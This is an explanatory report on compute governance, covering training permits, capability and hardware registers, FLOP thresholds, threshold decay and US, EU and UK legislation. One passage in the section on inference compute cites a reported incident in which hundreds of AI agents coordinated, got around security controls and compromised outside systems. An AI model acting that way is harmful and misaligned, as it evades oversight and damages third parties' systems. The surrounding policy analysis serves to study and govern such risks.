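# Enforcing compute governance: authorisation of AI training and registration of AI hardware

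## What authorisation and hardware registration schemes try to do

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that developers need to build and run it. In its strictest form, developers would need a permit before a large training run, an official record would list what the most capable models can do, and owners and sellers of AI chips would report their chips to a public authority. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and California have tried milder requirements. The strict form exists mainly in bills, campaign briefings and research papers.

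### Training runs, AI chips and how to count compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In a training run, computers process large amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts the data well. Developers usually then improve the model with smaller rounds of training, called fine-tuning. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but popular services give so many answers that inference accounts for most AI compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A regulator who finds a busy data centre therefore cannot assume that anyone is training a model there.

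AI training runs on AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 that perform many calculations at once. Fast data connections between them distinguish them from the chips in gaming computers. A cluster is a group of chips that operates as one system, usually inside a single data centre. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling.

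The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run, and FLOP per second gives the speed of a chip. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. To estimate what a cluster can do, one multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the length of the run in seconds. If 20,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, the sum is

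20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Engineers can also estimate training compute from the model itself. The standard formula is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) in the training data. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Having two ways to estimate compute helps enforcement, because an inspector who knows a firm's chips can check what the firm declares about its model.

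### Why regulators look to hardware

Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone with a copy can make another. Governments can try to restrict them through contracts, intellectual property law and criminal law, but these work badly across borders. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. Tim Hwang drew attention to their political importance in 2018, and two later works turned the idea into a programme for regulators. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for verifying rules on large training runs. Sastry and colleagues (2024), from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, made the general case for hardware as a point of control.

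Proponents point first to the size of the data centres. One of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 probably has a capacity above 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it by refusing to sell or rent it, or by disconnecting it. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, but they cannot do the same for a research team's talent. Very few firms make the chips. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produced. The supply chain is still narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need.

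A register could also be narrow, leaving out phones, laptops and game consoles. AI chips for data centres made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, according to figures from 2024 work that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge summarises.

Most product law deals with sale and use, but there are reasons for a government to regulate AI training as well. According to Sastry and colleagues, use is much harder to police than training, because a single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips and its owner can publish the weights or a thief can steal them. Some harms could also arise inside the developer before any release. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment too, but argue that such rules alone would not protect against the most severe risks.

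Shavit modelled his proposal on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and since 1970 states have relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify which purpose they serve. AI hardware is similar, since a harmless training run and a criminal one look the same from outside. Shavit proposed that each chip's built-in software save occasional snapshots of the weights, that developers keep a transcript of every training run, and that inspectors check snapshots from a sample of chips against the transcripts. The countries that produce chips would track each one, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Shavit described the scheme as a set of open engineering problems.

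Several problems with these schemes are still unsolved. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that those an international treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature. The stock of chips has also grown. In 2023, Shavit worried about the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that manufacturers had already sold, many without the necessary security features; Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million for 2026. Developers have also become better at spreading one training run over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that this weakens the assumption that a large run needs a large and visible building.

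### Three instruments and what each can do alone

An authorisation regime is a legal rule that forbids certain training or deployment without permission from a public authority. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, proposes a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above a set capacity. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who rents their chips and for what.

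A capability register is an official record of what specified AI models can do, such as whether they can write working attack code or copy themselves to other machines. It is meant to let rules take effect when a dangerous ability appears, whatever the size of the training run.

A hardware register is an official record of AI chips, their owners, their locations and their transfers. An employee of the AI company Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, described one in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already marked each chip with a number that is fairly hard to remove. The register would link each number to the chip's owner, and its keeper would update the entry whenever the chip changed hands, broke or was retired.

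Suppose a firm buys 20,000 H100s and plans the 100-day run from the calculation above, in a country that wants to control runs of that size.

If a country has only an authorisation rule, the authority can insist on safety tests or better security before a training run begins, but only when a firm is honest enough to apply. It has no list of chip owners to help it spot firms that train without applying, and it has to take each applicant's word for the size of the run.

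A capability register would record what the authority cares about most, such as whether a model can break into computer networks. Permits and chip counts don't provide this information. But testers can only examine a model that is at least partly trained, and only if someone gives them access. A copy of the weights may be elsewhere by the time they finish.

If the authority has only a hardware register, it knows that a firm owns 20,000 chips and can calculate the largest training run those chips could complete in a given time. It does not know whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and no rule forbids either. If the firm rents its chips, the register lists only the cloud provider, so the authority does not know about the firm unless the provider must check its customers.

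An authority with all three could compare the list of large chip owners with the permit applications and ask every owner without a permit how they are using their chips, though it would still need a way to verify the answers.

### The four steps of enforcement

Enforcing such a scheme takes four steps: knowing who has the means to train a powerful model, deciding who may do so, checking what they do, and responding to a breach. The scheme fails if any step fails. For example, closely inspecting declared sites does nothing to check training at an undeclared one, and proving a breach achieves little if nobody has the power to stop the training run.

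Knowledge of who owns AI chips and where they are is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with legal powers and intelligence services should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips feasible because few factories make them. As the amount of hardware needed for a violation shrinks, they expect efforts to find chips already in hidden sites to fail first.

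An authority needs a standard for deciding who may train AI models, but compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some narrow models could be dangerous even at small scale. The *Asterisk* essay acknowledged in 2023 that tests of what models can do were in their infancy. If the conditions for a permit depend on poor tests, the permit will reassure people without making anything safer.

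Ansari notes that the EU, the United States under its former rules and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by the companies themselves, and that none of them had an independent technical means of verifying those figures. The American experience showed that a government can administer a reporting duty, but not whether the reports would stay accurate if a company had a reason to cheat.

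The response could be a fine, a prosecution, the seizure of chips or an order to end the run. It has to come within weeks or months because developers work so fast. *Asterisk* contrasts this with the antitrust case against the Bell telephone company, which took about a decade. A closer precedent is Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods, which the American authorities closed by finding the data centres that hosted it. The United States is still debating whether the government should have the power to shut down AI models. According to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading firms to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous.

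### What is in force in late 2026

The main compute-based rules now in force require developers to test models, publish information and report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models above a compute threshold to evaluate them, probe them for weaknesses and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Neither law requires a permit for a training run. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips, and the United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers.

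Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the nearest thing the United States had to a hardware register. It required companies to tell the federal government about very large training runs, and about the location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Requiring permission to train AI is still only a proposal in both the United States and Europe. The US bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that British legislators also have a bill against superintelligent AI. The mandatory evaluations discussed in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),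 would create something closer to a capability register. MIRI welcomes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as a first step.

Chip tracking has advanced furthest. A senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill on 8 December that would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A former White House official said it would also require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The House had yet to vote on the bill. One of the proposals behind this effort, the Chip Security Act, would have companies confirm chips' locations through inspections, written attestations or signals from the chip (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). But the March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems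 With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not produce a register of the chips inside the United States.

### Reach abroad and privilege at home

A country that managed all four steps within its borders might still be unable to stop unauthorised training elsewhere. Its inspectors have no right of entry abroad, and a developer can move chips to another country or rent them there. *Asterisk* argued in 2023 that the United States could impose a scheme almost alone, because American companies designed all the advanced chips and the key suppliers in Taiwan and the Netherlands would almost certainly cooperate. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) were less confident. They expected countries with young AI industries, including France, South Korea and the United Arab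 Emirates, to hesitate before joining an American-led regime. France's AI Commission had already complained that the American order of 2023 helped to reinforce "American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". Control over suppliers can keep new chips out of a country, but it doesn't extend to chips already there, and it may push that country to build its own.

Critics of licensing, whose objections Sastry and colleagues record, expect it to keep out competitors, concentrate power and lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms come to steer the regulator. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominated the rental of AI chips outside China, and most major developers of large models belonged to or partnered with one of them. If cloud providers had to check their customers, these companies would be asking their own rivals what they planned to train.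 The regulator would also hold commercial secrets, which an official could take to a job in the industry. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls to industrial-scale compute. This would spare small firms the paperwork, but a firm that wanted to grow past the threshold would still have to apply for a permit that its larger competitors already held.

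## Choosing the thresholds that bring developers and clusters under the rules

Thresholds determine which developers must apply for a permit and which chip owners must register. If the authority sets a threshold too high, a dangerous model can escape the scheme, and if it sets one too low, officials spend their time on university laboratories. Most legislators have set thresholds in FLOP because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the main reason to use compute is that it identifies potentially dangerous systems early and easily, though imperfectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute only as an initial filter that narrows down which models a regulator should examine.

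### From chips to operations

The formula behind the previous section's example is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation, the share of peak speed reached, stays below 100 per cent mostly because chips wait for data and for each other. In that example, one H100 running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A developer would therefore need about 29,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, 2,900 to reach 10^25 and 290 to reach 10^24. At roughly 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the power draw of the Amazon cluster described earlier, those runs would need 36, 3.6 and 0.36 megawatts. The largest site is hard to hide, but the smallest would be hard to notice on a city's grid.

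Developers can use fewer chips if they train for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 100 days on a larger cluster takes 290 days on 10,000 H100s. A regulator who knows only the number of chips can calculate the most compute a firm could have used in a given time, without trusting the firm's figure for utilisation. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, which is impossible in practice, an owner of 5,000 H100s would need more than 230 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

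Whether a training run crosses a threshold counted in operations can depend on its number format. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. California's law counts every integer or floating-point operation alike. Two firms could therefore use identical clusters for 100 days, and only the one that chose 8-bit numbers would cross the threshold. Expressing a cluster threshold in H100-equivalents avoids this problem, because the unit fixes the precision.

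### The lines in law and in proposals

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties on testing and incidents. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 for training runs. Its threshold for clusters was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to Ansari.

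Campaigners want lower thresholds. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a training licence above 10^25 FLOP and a compute licence for data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) would set both thresholds lower, at 10^24 FLOP for training and 16 H100-equivalents for clusters.

| Rule or proposal | Training line (FLOP) | H100s to reach it in 100 days | Cluster line, in H100s |
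|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 2,900 | none |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 29,000 | none |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | 29,000 | 100,000 |
| ControlAI licences | 10^25 | 2,900 | 100 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^24 | 290 | 16 |

The cluster threshold should be well below the training threshold. Otherwise a developer can complete a covered run on an unregistered cluster. Under the American order, a firm with 50,000 H100s could have finished a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days without having to report its cluster, so the government would have depended on the firm to report the run. Under ControlAI's proposal, a cluster just below the threshold would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. To finish in 100 days, an evader would have to join 29 such clusters.

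The treaty draft leaves a similar margin. A cluster of 16 H100s, which fits in two standard servers, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 18 such clusters could reach it together in 100 days. Eighteen sites are not many for a determined government. Rahman found that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over small sites, so even this threshold would not rule out a hidden run.

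### How a fixed line decays

A threshold in FLOP stands in for what a model can do, and the exchange rate between the two keeps changing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α describes how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 per cent. Once all the models are on one scale, it is possible to estimate how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. The reduction is about sixfold a year.

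At that rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fall sixfold each year, to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The number of H100s needed to supply that compute in 100 days will fall from 29,000 today to 4,800 after one year, 800 after two and about 130 after three. A legislature that wanted its threshold to mark a constant level of capability would have to cut it tenfold about every 15 months.

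The rate is uncertain. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that pace, the requirement would be 5.9 × 10^25 after a year and would take more than four years to fall to 10^25. The sixfold figure is the better guide to current language models, but it depends on reducing all abilities to a single number, a simplification that Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

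It may also exaggerate how quickly low thresholds become outdated. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that activates only part of the network at a time saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If so, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP could stay meaningful for longer than one of 10^26 FLOP.

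Meanwhile, the training compute of leading models doubles about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, a developer just under 10^25 would pass 10^26 in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore misses new models that achieve more with less compute and catches a growing number of ordinary ones.

Which of these errors matters more depends on the threshold's purpose. If the authority fears a particular ability, such as helping someone to make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall every year, because the compute needed for that ability does. But if it wants to watch the most capable models, whose behaviour people understand least, the threshold should follow the frontier, which has usually meant raising it. Proposals often don't state which purpose they serve. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, which makes sense for watching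 the frontier but not for containing a fixed danger.

### What Anthropic's figures do to a 10^26 rule

Outsiders long had to guess how much compute the leading models took to train. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN quotes this line from the post: "In many cases they used considerably less." Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified on X that the count includes training after the first stage.

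If American law had required a permit for every run above 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without applying for one. This is a much worse result than the decay calculation alone would suggest, because these models were at or near the frontier when they came out, rather than matching last year's abilities with less compute.

SB 53 holds up somewhat better because it covers the developer, and a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Nesov guesses that those in Anthropic's top range, Fable and Mythos, did exceed 10^26 FLOP. But developers must publish transparency reports only for new frontier models, so Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without one, however capable it was. The EU's presumption would cover the same model because its threshold is 10^25.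 Kaplan's statement gives no lower bound, so nobody outside the company can tell how many Claude models a 10^25 rule would miss.

Enforcement abroad becomes harder as the compute a secret project needs falls. A project that needs 10^26 FLOP must run 29,000 H100s for 100 days, but one that needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP can use 8,700 for the same period. backslashN concludes that treaties that rely on verifying compute are in trouble, because chips outside the monitored clusters may soon be enough for dangerous work, if they aren't already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities take. He supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that better methods have since cut the requirement threefold, in which case a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

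Both of his numbers are guesses. Even if they are right, another year of sixfold progress would bring the requirement down to 1.7 × 10^25. His argument gives governments perhaps an extra year or so, but it does not justify keeping the threshold fixed.

### Compute after pretraining

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When legislators first discussed thresholds, pretraining was usually assumed to take about 99 per cent of the compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that the later stages took 10 to 20 per cent by 2025, and many observers expected that share to rise.

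Kaplan's post shows how much a rule based only on pretraining would miss. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a much better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149). Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A compute limit that covered only pretraining would create the same incentive.

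SB 53 avoids that mistake by counting compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some cases where it is still hard to decide what belongs in the total. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and the rule could include or exclude that compute. Runs fail and restart from a saved copy, so the same stretch of training may happen twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training.

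Whether a model meets a threshold can depend on which compute is counted. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 for generating data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, but it falls to 9 × 10^25, below a 10^26 threshold, if data generation is excluded. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit such choices about what to count, and American states to set different rules for them. A regulator could solve both problems by writing a detailed counting standard, but it would have to revise the standard frequently and would need access to the developer's logs to apply it.

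No counting standard will help much with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations. Ansari lists distillation among the ways around a threshold, along with fine-tuning and splitting a run across reporting boundaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a powerful successor below the threshold. It is unclear whether the successor should count as covered, or how to divide the credit between the model and the human researchers.

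### Compute spent on running models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better the longer it worked on a question, so much of its ability depended on compute that the operator uses after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though its training compute almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. Operators can also run many copies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes such a case, the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised outside systems.

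A training threshold does not count any of this computation, but a cluster threshold does, because it applies to capacity regardless of how the chips are used. That is a good reason to have both, even in a country that trusts its developers to report their training runs. The drawback is a much longer register. Most AI compute goes to inference, so a threshold of 100 H100s would cover many businesses that have never trained a large model and do not intend to.

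### Triggers based on what a model can do

A rule tied to a capability register would cover the small, efficient models that a FLOP threshold misses. But developers could not use it to decide whether to apply for permission to train, because there is no model to test before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that capabilities are hardest to establish during training, when some of the worst risks may arise.

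They also see a perverse incentive for companies not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under regulation. That would be harmful at present, since the public relies on developers' own tests for much of what it knows about these models. The problem is smaller if outsiders do the testing and if the company is already under the scheme for some other reason. A capability trigger therefore works better as an additional check on companies already in the scheme, where it could halt a training run or block a release, than as the test for bringing them in. Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to a capability trigger limited to models that clearly exhibit highly dangerous abilities.

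### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the spending test with a training threshold. Spending on this scale is easier for a generalist official to follow than training methods, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

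Regulating the company rather than each model also avoids having to decide where one model ends and the next begins. The developer would report regularly on all its models, and again before any decision likely to make them much more capable. The rules could cover risks that aren't specific to one model, such as theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee. A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and with so few firms to watch, the attempt would be easy to notice.

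SB 53 uses revenue as its measure of size. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million during 2025, according to analyses by the California Assembly. Revenue is the weaker test because a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell escapes the heaviest duties, and so would a government project. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure, includes criteria that such a laboratory could meet: more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $1 billion in capital raised, or more than 500 AI staff.

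The serious weakness of any size test is that dangerous abilities get cheaper to develop. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the equivalent run would need 800 H100s and cost less than $4 million. That figure excludes staff and failed experiments, but it is far below a $1 billion line. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A size test also requires reliable accounts, which a regulator can demand from a domestic company but usually not from a foreign one.

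Some recent proposals would measure all the compute a company uses for research, including the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling a company's research compute without changing its labour would speed up progress by about 37 per cent, even if no single run became larger. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all its chip-hours by purpose and publish the shares. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of the company's compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute.

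A total of this kind would be harder to evade by splitting a run into pieces or stopping just below a threshold. It would also suit the situation Kaplan describes, in which a company reaches the frontier with moderate-sized runs after extensive experimenting. However, the difficulty would shift from counting operations to classifying them, and a company under pressure could label research as customer service. Dean and Larsen accept that basic logging would not be enough to counter such mislabelling, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

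### Moving the line

Legislators who keep a compute threshold can let someone adjust it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows updates but has no formula for making them automatically. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law only asks the Department of Technology for recommendations, so every change needs a new act. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a legislature that takes two years to respond will have a threshold 36 times too high for the ability it meant to cover.

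Dollar thresholds are a poor way to adjust the rules automatically. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It indexed its dollar amounts to inflation, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. But the price of compute tends to fall while other prices rise. If the rental price in the example above dropped from $2 to $1, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $69 million and fall outside the bill's scope, though the model would be just as capable. The bill also included a better method, under which a state agency would have set new compute thresholds by regulation from 2027.

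*Training Compute Thresholds* discusses another alternative, "effective compute", in which the regulator multiplies the operations in a training run by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year would count as 1.8 × 10^27. The legal threshold could then stay fixed. The multiplier is hard to determine because developers differ in efficiency and guard their methods, and an industry average would overstate the abilities of less efficient firms and understate those of the leaders.

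A published schedule is simpler. The law could start at 10^26 and divide the threshold by six each year, with a power to pause if progress slowed. Firms would know the thresholds in advance, and the authority would not have to win a political argument for each reduction. But the scheme would grow quickly. In the third year it would reach developers with 130 H100s, which is close to ControlAI's threshold for clusters, and permits designed for a handful of companies would apply to start-ups and university groups.

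Opposition begins well before that point. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that set its threshold at 10^25. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His prediction is plausible if the threshold stays fixed while training budgets keep growing, and more plausible if the threshold falls. But he is objecting to the burden, which does not show that the smaller models would be safe.

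Duties could vary with size to limit the burden. Small developers could register and answer questions, and only the largest runs, or models that had failed a test, would need a permit. California may move in this direction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing both during training and before release. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and then every year, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

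## Designing the authorisation procedure and the capability register

Thresholds determine which developers the rules cover. Legislators must then decide what those developers have to do before they train or release a model, and what happens if the authority does not respond. A developer can finish a large training run in 100 days, and a new agency could easily take longer than that to read the application.

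The table orders the main legal designs from the mildest to the strictest.

| Design | Example | What the authority must know when the developer acts | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Great American AI Act draft | Nothing | The developer goes ahead |
| Registration | UK superintelligence bill, for suppliers of compute | Whether the entry is complete | Depends on whether filing is enough |
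| Testing before deployment | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Whether the developer has cooperated | A developer that has cooperated may release |
| Permit before training | Sanders-Casar bill, H.R. 10538 | Whether a model that does not exist yet will be safe enough | Nobody may train |
| Prohibition | UK superintelligence bill, for superintelligence | Nothing in advance, but later enough to prosecute | The activity is still a crime |

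California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act fits none of these rows, because it would ration computing power instead of judging particular models.

### Notification and registration

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million in the previous year, so a laboratory without revenue would not even have to report.

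Developers would have to publish a report on each new model covering its intended uses, risk assessments and safeguards "before, or concurrently with" its release, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The government could therefore learn of a model at the same time as the developer's customers.

Developers with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor to check it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors but not the models. To pass, a framework would have to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy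 over $1 billion of property. A private auditor would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic. The auditor would report to CAISI and could refer violations to prosecutors, who could ask a court for an injunction, but this would be a slow way to stop an imminent release.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws aimed at AI development. As of December 2026 nobody had formally introduced it, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

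Registration works like notification, except that the developer may not act until an entry exists. Officials can insist on a complete form, but they cannot refuse an entry because they object to the model. Processing delays do no harm if a filing takes effect on arrival, but they turn the register into an informal permit system if an official has to confirm the filing first.

None of the bills in the table would register models in this way, but the British bill would register suppliers. Under clause 12 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the Home Secretary may designate companies that supply AI computing power in the United Kingdom, starting with the largest, and must publish the list. Each designated supplier keeps its own record of customers, the amount of compute they receive and, as far as it knows, their purpose, and submits regular returns on its total capacity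 and biggest customers. Designation is optional, so the Home Secretary could leave the list empty, but removing a supplier from it needs Parliament's approval.

### Testing without a verdict

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory. Section 4(a) would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Section 4(b) would forbid them to deploy a system unless they comply. The threshold for advanced systems is 10^26 operations, which the Secretary of Energy could change by a rule that Congress approves, according to the bill-summary site CongressDocket.

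Under the bill, no official approves or rejects a model. The department must give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the report has no deadline and release does not depend on its contents. A developer that joined the programme and answered every request could release a model that had done badly in every test, or release it before testing finished.

The Secretary could still delay a model considerably by repeatedly asking for more material, because release is unlawful while a developer has failed to meet a valid request. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly argues that, although the bill grants no power of oversight, the duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme". It also notes that the bill provides no new money. An underfunded programme with no deadline could leave developers waiting for testers to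 tell them what cooperation requires.

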